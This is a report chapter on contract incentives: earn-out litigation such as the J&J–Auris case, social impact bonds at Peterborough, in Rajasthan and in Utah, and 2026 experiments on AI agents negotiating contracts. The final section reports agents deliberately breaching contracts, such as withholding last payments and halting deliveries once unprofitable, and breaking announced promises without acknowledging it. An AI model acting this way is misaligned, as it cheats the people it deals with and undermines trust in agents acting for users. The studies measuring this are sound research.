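Fortis Advisors, representing Auris's former shareholders, sued in October 2020. In September 2024, Will ruled for them on most of the iPlatform claims and on the fraud claim, but found no breach over the Monarch milestones. To calculate damages, Will took the two sides' estimates, made at the time of the sale, of the chance of meeting each missed iPlatform milestone, blended them, and multiplied the milestone payment by the result.

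| Milestone | Full payment | Estimated chance | Damages in 2024 | Damages after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPlatform clearance | $400 million | 75% | $300 million | None |
| Five later clearances | $750 million | 80% | $600 million | $600 million |
| Monarch lung treatment (fraud) | $100 million | – | $61 million | $61 million |

With interest, the 2024 award came to just over $1 billion. The Supreme Court removed the $300 million in January 2026 and upheld the rest. The final judgment was about $811 million, presumably because of interest. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, calls it the largest earn-out award in Delaware's history.

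The $600 million depended on the written effort clause. J&J argued that the ten factors let it put profit and competitiveness ahead of the milestones. LeGrow rejected this reading because it would have left the word "priority" without effect. J&J could use the factors to adjust its effort within the range it gave priority devices, but not to stop treating iPlatform as a priority device. The only comparable priority device was Velys, which J&J had never put through a contest like Project Manhattan or a forced merger with another robot.

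The $300 million depended on the implied duty of good faith, which applies to every contract in Delaware. The contract tied each clearance milestone to a 510(k), a clearance for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Four months after closing, the regulator said new surgical robots like iPlatform could no longer use this route for their first clearance. Auris could instead seek "De Novo" clearance, meant for new kinds of device. J&J's own analysts expected this to add about 60 days, well within the five months of slack in the schedule.

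Will reasoned that the contract did not address such a change and that good faith required J&J to pursue the new route and treat it as equivalent. The Supreme Court disagreed. Courts use the duty of good faith to fill a gap only when the parties could not have anticipated what happened, and the regulator had warned Auris before the sale that a 510(k) might not suit iPlatform. The regulator later reassured Auris, but LeGrow held that this made the change unlikely but still foreseeable. The parties could have written "510(k) or any replacement" into the contract but did not.

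An iPlatform with De Novo clearance could have served as the comparison device for later 510(k) applications, so J&J still had to pursue that clearance for the sake of the five later milestones. If J&J had obtained it on time, the robot Auris's sellers promised would have been cleared for the operations they promised, but they would have had no right to the first $400 million.

The damages also leave a buyer with some reason to obstruct. J&J would have owed $750 million if all five later clearances had succeeded, but after losing in court it owed only $600 million for them before interest. On average, damages should equal what the buyer would have paid without obstructing, since some milestones fail anyway. A buyer that expects some sellers to settle cheaply or never sue will therefore gain by obstructing, unless legal fees and damage to its reputation cancel the gain.

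### A clause that barred only intended harm

*Lazard Technology Partners, LLC v. Qinetiq North America Operations LLC* (Strine, 2015) shows how much less protection sellers have without an effort clause. Qinetiq paid $40 million for Cyveillance, a cyber technology company, and promised up to $40 million more if revenue reached a certain level. The contract barred Qinetiq from diverting or deferring revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting the Earn-Out Payment". Revenue fell short, Qinetiq paid nothing more, and the sellers sued.

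The sellers argued that Qinetiq should not have taken actions it knew would make the earn-out less likely. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the sellers had to prove Qinetiq acted at least partly to avoid the payment, and the trial judge had found no such proof. Under this clause, a buyer that closes a sales office only to save on rent is not in breach, even if it knows that revenue will fall below the target as a result.

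The sellers' good-faith argument also failed. During negotiations, they had asked Qinetiq to provide enough capital and staff to achieve the earn-out, to keep bidding for contracts as before and not to move business elsewhere. Qinetiq refused all three requests. Strine held that a court should not use the duty of good faith to give sellers protections they had asked for and failed to get.

The contract with Auris's sellers had a similar ban on intentional avoidance, and the finance chief's reply might have been enough to prove a breach of it. But few buyers put such a motive in writing. Under the effort clause, the sellers didn't have to prove motive for Project Manhattan, which Will held was a breach by itself.

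### How much earn-out money sellers receive

Buyers pay only about a fifth of the maximum earn-out, according to SRS Acquiom's *2024 M&A Claims Insights Report*, which covers 100 sales outside the life sciences whose earn-outs had come due. More than $3.6 billion was at stake in those sales.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Sales where the buyer paid some or all of the earn-out | 59% |
| Share of the maximum paid across all 100 sales | 21% |
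| Share of the maximum paid in the median sale | 14% |
| Sales where the sellers contested the result | 28% |
| Contested sales where the sellers got more | 17% |
| Sales where the dispute went to a final judgment | 3% |

SRS Acquiom still used the 21% figure in its 2026 summary and reported that buyers of life sciences companies paid 19% of the milestone money that had come due. Only about five of the 28 groups of sellers who contested the result got more money, and renegotiation added $132 million in all, less than 4% of the maximum. The data exclude pending disputes, so the true rate of disputes is probably higher.

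These figures don't show how often buyers game earn-outs. Sellers may agree to ambitious targets because they are optimistic or because the buyer will not pay more for easy ones, and a product that fails on its merits looks the same in the data as one the buyer neglected. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often businesses reach such milestones when the buyer makes a real effort. The estimates in the Auris case, 75% and 80%, are far above 19%, but a surgical robot seeking clearance is more likely to succeed than many of the experimental drugs in the life sciences figure.

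### Terms that protect sellers

Buyers tend to resist limits on how they run the business. Mondaq's *Earning Your Earnouts* sums up their position as "we bought it, we own it, we run it", and says the compromise is often a clause like Qinetiq's. Sellers with more bargaining power can ask for stronger terms.

| Term | What it protects sellers against | What it costs the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Inward effort standard: the buyer treats the business as it treats its own products | Favouring the buyer's own products | Freedom to change priorities, and having to open its files in a lawsuit |
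| Outward effort standard: the buyer does what similar companies would do | A buyer that neglects all its products | The risk that a court judges it by companies with different budgets and plans |
| Operating covenants: the buyer keeps up stated spending, staff or sales work | Specific kinds of neglect, whatever the motive | Money spent on a plan that may no longer make sense |
| Acceleration: the earn-out falls due at once if, for example, the buyer sells or cancels the product | Ending the product to escape the payment | Paying for results that might never have come |
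| Neutral accountant: an independent expert settles disputes about the figures | Manipulating the count | Fees, and the last word on the accounts |

The Auris contract used what Fried Frank's *M&A/PE Quarterly, September 2024* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, calls an "inward-facing" standard. Such a standard works best when the buyer has a similar product that it treats well. Without Velys, the court would have had little to compare iPlatform with. An outward-facing standard avoids this problem, but the sellers have to find out what other companies do with products at the same stage, which those companies seldom publish. Either standard is expensive to enforce. The Auris case took more than five years, 1.5 million documents and 32 trial witnesses, and a case that size would make little sense for sellers owed $2 million.

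Operating covenants are easier to check because a court can count engineers or dollars. But buyers can game them in the same way contractors do. A buyer that must keep 50 engineers on a product can assign its 50 weakest. The covenants also cover only what the sellers thought of. The Auris contract allowed J&J to reach the milestones with a combined robot, so a simple headcount rule would not have stopped J&J from adding 200 Verb employees.

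Acceleration gives the buyer a reason not to cancel a product that might still succeed, but it can also discourage the buyer from cancelling a bad one. If cancelling iPlatform had made all its milestone payments fall due, J&J would have owed up to $1.15 billion even if the robot had been unsafe. To avoid paying, J&J could have kept a few engineers on the project until the deadlines passed. Sellers can prevent this by defining cancellation as spending below a set amount, and the two sides can limit the cost by accelerating only part of the payment.

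The wording of the milestone also matters. Drawing on the Auris appeal, *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) suggests that a milestone should cover the possibility that the regulator drops or replaces the approval it names. J&J would have given up little by agreeing to this at signing, when both sides thought such a change unlikely, and the term would have been worth $300 million to the sellers.

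Sellers also need information, because the buyer keeps the records. *Buyer blocked earnout data after $180M deal, Delaware court finds* (Santiago, 2026) reports a recent case in which an executive of the buyer admitted not having read the earn-out terms. In *Post-Close M&A Disputes in 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 500 deal professionals by the investment bank Lincoln International, about 60% thought buyers skewed the accounts they prepare at closing to favour themselves. Those accounts settle the purchase price rather than an earn-out, but the buyer has the same motive when it reports the sales that trigger one. Once the sellers have the figures, a neutral accountant can decide whether sales reached $575 million, the first Auris target, but not whether J&J tried hard enough to reach it. An accountant could not have helped with the clearances either, because nobody disputed that iPlatform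 had none.

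## Three contracts meant to pay for impact: Peterborough, Educate Girls and Utah

The damages in the Auris case depended on an estimate of what would have happened if the buyer had behaved differently. Paying for impact requires a similar estimate as the baseline. The American job training measures failed to track impact, and the HFC-23 factories could influence their own baselines. Three contracts that began between 2010 and 2015 were meant to do better. Two used a comparison group, and the third used a test score instead.

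All three were social impact bonds, in which investors pay for a service and a government or donor repays them with a return only if the service achieves an agreed result. The charities that provide the service can get their money upfront, so a small charity can take part without risking bankruptcy. Disley, Rubin and colleagues (2011) note in *Lessons learned from the planning and early implementation of the Social Impact Bond* that the name is misleading because nobody guarantees repayment.

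### Counting every prisoner at Peterborough

The first social impact bond funded help for men leaving Peterborough prison, in eastern England, after sentences of less than a year. The probation service did not supervise these men, and about 60% of them reoffended. Seventeen foundations and trusts committed £5 million in 2010, according to CNNMoney (2017). Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, raised the money and hired charities to run the One Service, which helped men with housing, benefits, work and addiction for up to a year after release. Taking part was voluntary.

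The Ministry of Justice and the Big Lottery Fund, which distributes lottery money to good causes, agreed to pay by this method:

1. List every man released from Peterborough after a short sentence, for two years or until the list reaches 1,000. A man stays on the list even if he refuses help.
2. Match each man with up to ten men of similar age, criminal record and offence released from other prisons.
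3. Count how many times courts convict each man for offences committed in the year after his release.
4. Subtract the Peterborough average from the comparison average, and pay a fixed sum for each reconviction avoided, up to a cap.

The investors would earn a payment for each group of about 1,000 men only if its reconvictions were at least 10% below the comparison group's. If no group reached 10%, they could still earn a payment for a 7.5% reduction across all the groups combined.

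An invented example shows how this changes the incentives. Help would cut a first-time prisoner's chance of one reconviction from 30% to 10%, and a persistent thief's convictions from five to four.

| Payment rule | Paid results from helping the first-time prisoner | Paid results from helping the thief |
|---|---|---|
| A price for each client who is not reconvicted | 0.9, of which 0.7 would have come anyway | 0 |
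| A price for each reconviction avoided among all men released | 0.2 | 1 |

Under the first rule, the contractor earns the most by signing up first-time prisoners and turning the thief away. Under the second, the contractor gains nothing by turning him away, because his five convictions still count. It also no longer gets paid for the 0.7, because similar men in the comparison group stay out of trouble at the same rate.

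Matching alone would not have prevented creaming. If only the One Service's clients had counted, its staff could have picked the men most determined to change, and matching on police records would not have accounted for that determination. Counting everyone, whether or not they became clients, closed this gap within the prison. Disley and colleagues point out that investors in a national scheme could still cream by choosing the most promising prisons.

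Counting every reconviction reduced the gain from parking but did not remove it. The contractor now earns something for taking the thief from five convictions to four, but it still earns nothing by helping a man whom help won't change, and it may now neglect first-time prisoners. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change which men are financially worth helping. The measure also doesn't account for how serious the crimes are, so preventing a conviction for shoplifting earns as much as preventing one for assault.

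The One Service's staff behaved very differently from the British job adviser who might phone a "red" claimant once a month. The final evaluation report, *The payment by results Social Impact Bond pilot at HMP Peterborough* (Disley, Giacomantonio and colleagues, 2015), describes staff meeting men at the prison gate, even those who had said they didn't need it. Two caseworkers travelled to see men who had moved away. Paid caseworkers took higher-risk men, while most volunteers worked with lower-risk ones. Contact still faded quickly. Staff met 86% of men in the second group at the gate, but only 20% were still in touch after three months.

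This was only partly due to the contract. The charities' pay didn't depend on results, and many of the investors were foundations with a charitable interest in rehabilitation. One investor told the evaluators that, at worst, it would have paid for good services for offenders.

### What the Peterborough investors earned

| Men released | Reduction in reconvictions | Threshold | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
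| September 2010 to June 2012 | 8.4% | 10% | None |
| July 2012 to June 2014 | 9.7% | 10% | None |
| Both groups together | 9.0% | 7.5% | Investment repaid, plus about 3% a year |

The reduction figures come from the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*. Investors had expected a return of about 7.5% a year if every group achieved a 10% reduction.

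In *Peterborough Social Impact Bond* (Jolliffe and Hedderman, 2014), independent assessors matched 936 men from the first Peterborough group with 9,360 others. The Peterborough men averaged 1.42 reconvictions and the others 1.55, so the service appeared to have prevented about 122 reconvictions. Preventing about 23 more would have triggered an early payment. The assessors chose the comparison group without seeing anyone's reconvictions, so they could not bias the result, even by accident.

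The 8.4% estimate is very uncertain. If the men are treated as independent, the published averages and spreads imply a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 18%. The assessors had also tried their method on men released in 2008, before the One Service existed, and found that Peterborough's men already had 4% fewer reconvictions than the men they were matched with. That gap may have been chance, but if one of that size persisted, it would account for almost half of the 8.4%. Correcting for it would lower the combined reduction from 9% to about 5%, too little to trigger payment.

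A different problem, with the rule for who counted as a Peterborough prisoner, may have made the first result look worse. The rule included men who had left another prison and later served a short sentence at Peterborough, and such men tend to be reconvicted more often. The Ministry changed this rule for the second group. It also commissioned a review of the matching method, which found no clearly better version.

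A rule that counts everyone still depends on an accurate list of who qualifies. The prison gave Social Finance some wrong information, so the One Service helped 42 men who did not qualify and missed 41 who did. Social Finance wanted to count the men it had helped and leave out those it had missed. The Ministry said Social Finance should have dealt with the error. The assessors advised against adding the 42, because the comparison group might contain no suitable matches for them, and declined to rule on the 41, because they considered that a contractual question. Letting a contractor remove men it didn't help gives it a way to cream, even though leaving out the missed men may sound fair.

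### A randomised trial in Rajasthan

Educate Girls, an Indian charity, sends trained volunteers into rural schools to teach basic reading and maths and to persuade families to enrol girls who are out of school. From 2015 to 2018, the UBS Optimus Foundation put $270,000 into the charity's work in part of Rajasthan. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation agreed to pay for results. This kind of contract is called a development impact bond when a donor, rather than a government, pays for the results.

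About 80% of the payment depended on learning. The evaluation firm IDinsight grouped villages into 141 similar pairs and randomly chose one village from each pair for the programme. It tested pupils in Hindi, maths and English at the start and at the end of each school year, on a combined scale from 3 to 16. The impact was the total gain in the programme villages minus the total gain in the others.

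The charity could not pick easy villages to raise its measured impact. It helped decide which schools were practical to work in, but it did so before the draw, so both groups had the same mix of schools. It also gained nothing if weak pupils stayed home on test day, because IDinsight tested absent children at home and obtained scores for 96% of its sample in the programme villages.

Paying for total gains instead of average gains protected girls who were new to school. Suppose 100 pupils gain four levels each and the charity enrols ten more girls, who gain two each. The average falls from 4 to about 3.8, but the total rises from 400 to 420. A contract based on averages would have penalised the charity for enrolling them.

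The results appear in *Educate Girls Development Impact Bond* (Kitzmüller, McManus and colleagues, 2018), IDinsight's final evaluation.

| Running total | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra learning levels compared with control villages | 1,461 | 2,895 | 8,940 | 5,592 |
| Share of eligible out-of-school girls enrolled | 38% | 73% | 92% | 79% |

In the first year, the partners had lowered the learning target from 6,664, but the final result beat the original target too. Pupils in programme schools gained 28% more than those in control schools. The UBS Optimus Foundation got its money back plus $144,085, a return of 15% a year.

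Two-thirds of the extra learning came in the third year. Kitzmüller and colleagues credit the combination of regular testing and freedom to change the programme. Early results showed that children who were often absent were not benefiting, so the charity added home visits and remedial classes, and those children's gains caught up with those of regular attenders. Safeena Husain, the charity's founder, said in the Government Outcomes Lab's case study *Educate Girls* that the data had also led the charity to redesign its curriculum from scratch.

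The jump also came just before the test that decided the payment, when the American training centres' experience suggests effort would be greatest. Some of it may reflect teaching closer to a short, simple test. The control villages rule out a general improvement in schools, but they can't show whether pupils learned less of what the test left out. Payment also didn't depend on whether the gains lasted.

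The other 20% of the payment depended on enrolment, where the contract was weaker. Educate Girls drew up the list of out-of-school girls, and IDinsight checked the list and then the school registers. The partners decided that a census in the control villages would cost too much, so nobody knows how many of the 768 girls would have enrolled anyway. The charity could have raised its percentage by leaving girls who were hard to enrol off the list, if the checks missed the omissions. The contract also gave full credit when the error rate was below 10%. In the third year, IDinsight confirmed 148 of 155 reported enrolments, with four more awaiting a later check, and the charity got credit for all 155. None of this shows that the charity inflated the figures.

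### Utah's test score

In 2013 the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker began funding preschool places for poor children around Salt Lake City. They provided $7 million for five yearly intakes. The charity United Way of Salt Lake and the county promised to repay them for the first intake, and the state took over for later ones.

Each child took a picture vocabulary test on entering preschool. The contract treated those who scored in roughly the bottom 3% by national standards as likely to need special education. For each school year that one of these children went without it, investors earned 95% of what the state would have spent, or about $2,480 for the first intake. Payments could continue up to sixth grade, at about age 12.

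The test flagged 110 children in the first intake, and only one of them used special education in kindergarten. *Preschool Paying Off for Goldman Sachs and Utah Kids* (Wood, 2015) reports that the investors received $267,000.

The contract in effect assumed that all 110 would have needed special education without preschool. Its sponsors relied on an earlier study of 737 poor children who had attended a similar preschool. Crim, the head of United Way of Salt Lake, explains in *When Solid Data Leads to Action* that the test had flagged 238 of them, and only 11 of those had used special education by third grade. The sponsors concluded that preschool had kept the other 95% out of special education. But all the children had attended preschool, so the study couldn't show how many would have needed special education without it. A three-year-old can also score badly on a vocabulary test for reasons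 other than disability, such as speaking another language at home.

Critics objected soon after the first payment. Ravitch (2015), in *Goldman Sachs Profits by Investing in Social Impact Bonds*, quotes a New York Times article for which nine early-education experts reviewed the programme and found that its measure of success seemed to overstate the effect significantly. The article also reported that good preschools reduce the need for special education by at most half. The Center for Global Development's *A Social Impact Bond without the Impact* says experts expected about a third of low scorers to need special education at some point during school.

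The choice of baseline makes an enormous difference to what the $267,000 bought:

| Assumption about the 110 children | Would have used special education without preschool | Avoided it because of preschool | Cost for each child who avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would have needed it, as the contract implied | 110 | 109 | about $2,450 |
| A third would have needed it | 37 | 36 | about $7,400 |
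| Preschool halved the number who needed it | 2 | 1 | $267,000 |

The last row is only a rough estimate because it is based on one child. The second row probably makes the programme look better than it was, because it treats a risk spread over many school years as if it applied to kindergarten alone. Six of the 485 children above the cut-off used special education, according to a blog post, *Pay for Preschool Success* (2015). That is 1.2%, compared with 0.9% of the flagged children. Either preschool removed almost all the extra risk in the flagged group, or there was little extra risk to remove.

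The Utah contract's definition of the group that determined payment made failures rarer still. According to *Investing in Our Future*, a history of the project by Dubno, Innocenti and Terpstra, who worked on it, a child left that group if staff or parents suspected a disability and an assessment found that the child needed special education. The child kept the preschool place. Some of the children most likely to count as failures therefore dropped out of the count early, whereas at Peterborough a man stayed on the list whatever happened to him.

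The Center for Global Development says that under the payment terms, the investors would lose money if more than half the flagged children needed special education. If only a third would have needed it anyway, the investors could have made a profit even if the preschool helped no one.

### The sponsors' defence

Crim replied that local and national experts had checked the method and that the Times had compared Utah's poor children with children of all incomes. He also said the test was never meant to decide who was eligible for special education. This last point is correct but doesn't justify the baseline, because the contract still paid as if every low scorer would have needed special education.

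The sponsors' practical argument is better. Dubno and colleagues say that neither the state nor the school district could identify children who had not attended preschool, so existing records could not provide a comparison group. Their main aim was to get children off a waiting list and into preschool. If the list was longer than the number of new places, a lottery could have created a comparison group, but it would have meant following the children who lost.

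The Center for Global Development partly defended the contract, arguing that earlier research had shown good preschools work, so a rough measure might be good enough, especially with the investors' return capped at five percentage points above a benchmark borrowing rate. For the four later intakes, the maximum return was 6.4% to 7.3% a year. Like the HFC-23 caps, this cap limited the overpayment without correcting the baseline. The project also helped persuade Utah to fund preschool directly, and by 2023 the state was spending $12 million a year on it. That funding may be worth more than the first payment cost, but it doesn't show that the contract measured impact.

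Utah did guard against one serious risk, that schools would deny special education to children who need it. Schools have a reason to do this if they share in the payments for keeping children out of special education. Only the evaluator knew which children the test had flagged, so teachers could not single out those children and withhold referrals.

### Who counted, who set the baseline and who measured

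| | Peterborough | Educate Girls: learning | Educate Girls: enrolment | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counted | Every man released after a short sentence | Pupils in the target grades, including new and absent ones | Girls on a list the charity drew up | Low scorers, except those found to need special education during preschool |
| Baseline | Matched men from other prisons | Villages chosen at random | None | An assumption that all would need special education |
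| Who set it | Assessors, using a method in the contract | Evaluator, by random draw | – | Sponsors, with Goldman Sachs refining the financial model |
| Who measured results | Assessors, from police records | Evaluator, with its own tests | Evaluator, from school registers | A university researcher, from state records |

Utah's weakness was how the contract defined success, not dishonest counting. The state supplied the placement records, and the contractor could not easily change them. The researcher who evaluated the results, Mark Innocenti, had also helped to develop the financial model, but a more independent evaluator would still have counted 109 successes under the contract's definition.

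The comparison groups at Peterborough and in Rajasthan also prevented providers from knowing their exact targets in advance. An American training centre knew its target and could time its records to reach it. At Peterborough, the target depended on the reconvictions of men in other prisons, which the assessors counted only afterwards, so Social Finance could not have known in June 2014 how many more convictions it needed to prevent.

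### The price of a comparison group

Better measurement took time. The Peterborough plan allowed up to two years to fill a group, a year to see who reoffended, six months for cases to go through the courts, and four months for data and analysis. Agreeing on the first group's list and obtaining usable data took 11 months. Investors who committed money in 2010 learned in July 2017 that they would get it back. Disley and colleagues warn in their first report that investors who want quicker returns may favour short-term results over prevention.

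Comparison groups also have to be large. The planners at Peterborough considered covering only prisoners released to the surrounding county, but there were too few to separate a real effect from luck. They chose the 10% threshold because it was about the smallest reduction they could reliably detect among 1,000 men. As a result, a 9.7% reduction in the second group earned no early payment. The planners had calculated the 7.5% threshold for 3,000 men, but the Ministry applied it to about 2,000, which made a payment for luck more likely.

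Kitzmüller and colleagues acknowledge that the Educate Girls bond was expensive relative to the programme it funded. They suggest larger contracts and standard terms to spread the cost. A trial also requires some people to go without help, as 141 villages did in Rajasthan. Officials rejected a trial at Peterborough because nobody wanted to turn away prisoners who were eligible for help.

Finally, a change of policy can remove the comparison group. Peterborough was supposed to cover a third group of men and run until 2017. But the government introduced supervision for short-sentence prisoners across the country, with its own payment by results. This "removed the ability to judge the SIB against a control group" (Webster, 2017). For the third group, the Ministry paid a fee for services, whatever the results. The same problem would arise if a payer liked a pilot and extended it to everyone.

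Disley and colleagues suggest that payers in this position could compare results before and after a service begins. The Rajasthan trial shows how misleading that can be. Pupils in the programme villages improved most in Hindi, but pupils in the control villages also did well in Hindi, and the programme's effect on Hindi was only about a third of its effect on maths or English. Without the control villages, Educate Girls might have put more effort into the subject where it was helping least.

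## AI agents negotiating and breaking contracts

The payers in the three impact bonds paid what they owed, but AI agents in recent experiments often kept the money when nothing forced them to pay. Two experiments from the second half of 2026 had agents negotiate contracts with each other. ContractSim mainly tests whether agents keep to a contract that nobody enforces. In CT-Bench, software or an AI judge enforces the contract, and the researchers varied the contract's form.

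### A catering contract over 11 weeks

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) describes ContractSim, a simulation in which one AI agent plays a customer and another plays a caterer. The customer has $200 and needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in every delivery. The caterer makes these dishes from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The customer pays in odd weeks and the caterer delivers in even weeks, so there are six payments and five deliveries, ending with a payment.

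The agents have up to 50 rounds to agree, in ordinary English, on prices, quantities, payment dates and any other terms they want to add. After that they cannot talk, renegotiate or get refunds.

The game has six versions, which differ in how much money is at stake and how uncertain supplies are. In the two most uncertain versions, ingredient prices jump at random between two levels. Anything from half to all of an order arrives, but the caterer pays for the whole order. Up to two units of each stored ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the caterer knows these odds.

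To work out what a contract was worth, Sajja and Zimmermann needed to know how two competent and honest parties would carry it out. They wrote a program to play that part, which they call the Rational Conditional Complier:

1. It considers only plans that have at least a 95% chance of fulfilling the contract, and picks the most profitable. If no plan reaches 95%, it picks the most reliable one.
2. If the other side breaks the contract, it stops paying or delivering for good.

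A contract's value to each side is what that side would earn, on average, if two of these programs carried it out. A second program, the exploiter, never pays or delivers anything.

### Agreements without contingency clauses

Three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) negotiated in all nine pairings, three times in each of the game's six versions. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. In the four less uncertain versions, all nine pairings made contracts that on average benefited both sides. Seven pairings did so in one of the two highly uncertain versions, and only three did in the other, where the caterer had less money and the customer valued the food less.

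That last version leaves little room for error. One pizza, one pasta and one soup take two units of each ingredient, which cost $12 at average prices. Because only half an order may arrive, a caterer that wants to be certain of the first delivery has to order four units of each. That costs $24, more than the $21 at which the customer values the three dishes. The caterer can use some of the surplus later, but part of it spoils.

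A contingency clause can make such a contract cheaper to fulfil by settling in advance what happens when a delivery falls short. ContractSim can evaluate four kinds:

- substitution, which lets the caterer replace some dishes with others of equal value
- rollover, which adds missing dishes to the next delivery
- deduction, which lets the customer subtract the price of missing dishes from the next payment
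- termination, which lets either side stop for good after a breach.

With a rollover clause, for example, the caterer could order less and make up a missing soup two weeks later. Sajja and Zimmermann calculated that contracts with such clauses could earn both sides more at the same reliability. The agents included none. When the researchers told them to beware of default and consider contingency clauses, they added some, but the clauses did little to make the contracts more reliable, so forgetting to include them was not the agents' only problem.

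A simple program that opens with an ambitious demand and lowers it as the deadline approaches generally reached better contracts than the agents did. It also knew only its own side's position, so private information alone does not explain the agents' results. In 14% to 32% of negotiations, depending on the model, agents playing the caterer ended up with a worse deal than one they had already been offered.

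### How often agents broke contracts

To test performance separately from negotiation, Sajja and Zimmermann paired fresh agents with the benchmark programs under 180 contracts that a computer search, not the agents, had produced. The table shows how often agents were the first to break a contract with the conditional complier, and how many of those breaches looked deliberate.

| | Customer broke first | Judged deliberate | Caterer broke first | Judged deliberate |
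|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | – | 3% | – |

Averaged across the models, 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' breaches were deliberate, meaning the agent knowingly did less than it owed to profit. Two-thirds of Gemini's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. Some other agents misread the terms.

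These labels are less reliable than the breach rates. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned them in a single pass after reading each agent's reasoning and its record of orders and payments. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the customer, 63 of the 162 breaches had no usable reasoning. But another finding also suggests that many breaches were a choice. In the versions with uncertain supplies, agents breached contracts with a 95% chance of success no less often than those with a 55% chance, and contingency clauses didn't reduce breaches either.

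In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced a certain move in a simple game, then let them choose a move in private. The models chose a different move in 57% of cases, and most of them usually did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The models had not made these promises themselves, and breaking them carried no penalty. In ContractSim, the agents had the full contract in their instructions, which may be why the breaches are easier to find in their reasoning.

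### Withholding the last payment

GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until it had all the food, then withheld the final payment. It complied in 83% of the weeks when a payment was due, which is consistent with missing one payment in six. As the customer, it gained on average about $22 more than the honest program, which gained $144 from the contract. Like the buyer in an earn-out, it still owed money when it had nothing more to gain by paying.

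A caterer's temptation to stop delivering depends on the payment schedule. One of the computer-generated contracts requires five equal deliveries, each worth $36 at the agreed prices. The customer pays $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. After receiving the $68 in week 3, the caterer has only $50 still to come. The ingredients for the remaining four deliveries cost about $96 at average prices, even if none go missing. A caterer that cares only about profit stops there and is at least $46 better off than if it had finished the contract. Sajja and Zimmermann describe a Claude Opus 5 caterer that reasoned this way and stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

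Paying early helps a caterer with little money to buy ingredients, but it also gives the caterer less reason to finish. If nothing spoils or goes missing, each delivery costs the caterer about $24. Six equal payments of $30 would keep the caterer working to the end, because each delivery would bring in more than it cost. But the customer would then save $30 instead of $6 by withholding the last payment.

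Neither retaliation nor foresight prevents small breaches at the end of a contract. After the last delivery, the caterer can't retaliate against a customer that underpays, because it has nothing left to withhold. If the caterer could foresee the breach, it could refuse to sign, and Sajja and Zimmermann prove that under certain conditions this threat makes it rational for the customer to commit to complying. One condition is that the breach would leave the victim worse off than no deal. A caterer that expects to gain $50 still gains $44 if the customer withholds the last $6, so it would sign anyway.

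### Instructions, repeat dealing and enforcement

Adding a sentence or two of instruction cut breach rates sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. One version told agents to avoid being the first to violate the contract and to plan ahead so that they would not be forced to. Another told them that they were in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner if they breached. Telling agents to plan ahead and consider several possible outcomes, without mentioning breach, had no significant effect.

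Compliance reduced profits. Customers' earnings fell towards those of the honest program, so they lost most of what they had gained by not paying. Caterers' earnings fell well below the honest program's. A customer only has to pay on time, but a caterer has to buy enough spare ingredients to be reliable without wasting money, and the agents were evidently worse at this than the program. Such an instruction lowers the profit of the user who gives it and benefits the other side, so a user who cares only about this contract's profit has a reason to leave it out.

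Each game in ContractSim still stood alone, so the researchers tested a warning about repeat dealing and not repeat dealing itself. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested the real thing in four simple games where cooperation pays for the group but each player does better by leaving it to others. They measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved:

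| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 7% |
| New partners who can see a player's record | 23% to 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% |
| An enforced contract with payments between players | 80% |

The agents proposed contracts and voted on which to use, and software then made the payments. Automatic enforcement increased cooperation more than the prospect of meeting again did, and a public record increased it least. But these games involve one simple choice at a time, so a contract can list every possible move. The gains were also uneven. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what full cooperation would have given it, partly at its partners' expense, while the older GPT-4o earned 45%.

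### Contracts in code and contracts in words

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares forms of enforced contract using CT-Bench, a board game for two agents. The players cross a small board of coloured squares. Entering a red square uses up a red chip and entering a blue one uses up a blue chip, but one player starts with no blue chips and the other with no red ones. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who doesn't scores nothing.

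In the main version, agents cannot hand over chips in advance. They can only promise to pay for a partner's later step, and can later refuse. Without a contract, agents broke 32% of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1%, and the smaller of two Qwen models broke 94%.

Before the game starts, the agents can negotiate a contract about which squares each will pay for. In the code version, an AI judge turns the agreement into a list of squares and payers, both agents approve it, and software transfers the chips. In the version in words, the conversation itself is the contract. The judge rereads it at each turn and decides whether it covers the proposed move. On boards where neither player could finish without two chips from the other, the results were:

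| Contract | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|
| Code | 79% |
| None | 61% |
| Words | 46% |

A contract in words was worse than no contract, and bad judging doesn't seem to be the reason. The judge made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved. That check could not detect wrongful refusals, but they were probably not common, because in another version of the game, where players swapped chips directly, agents made about as many moves under contracts in words as under contracts in code.

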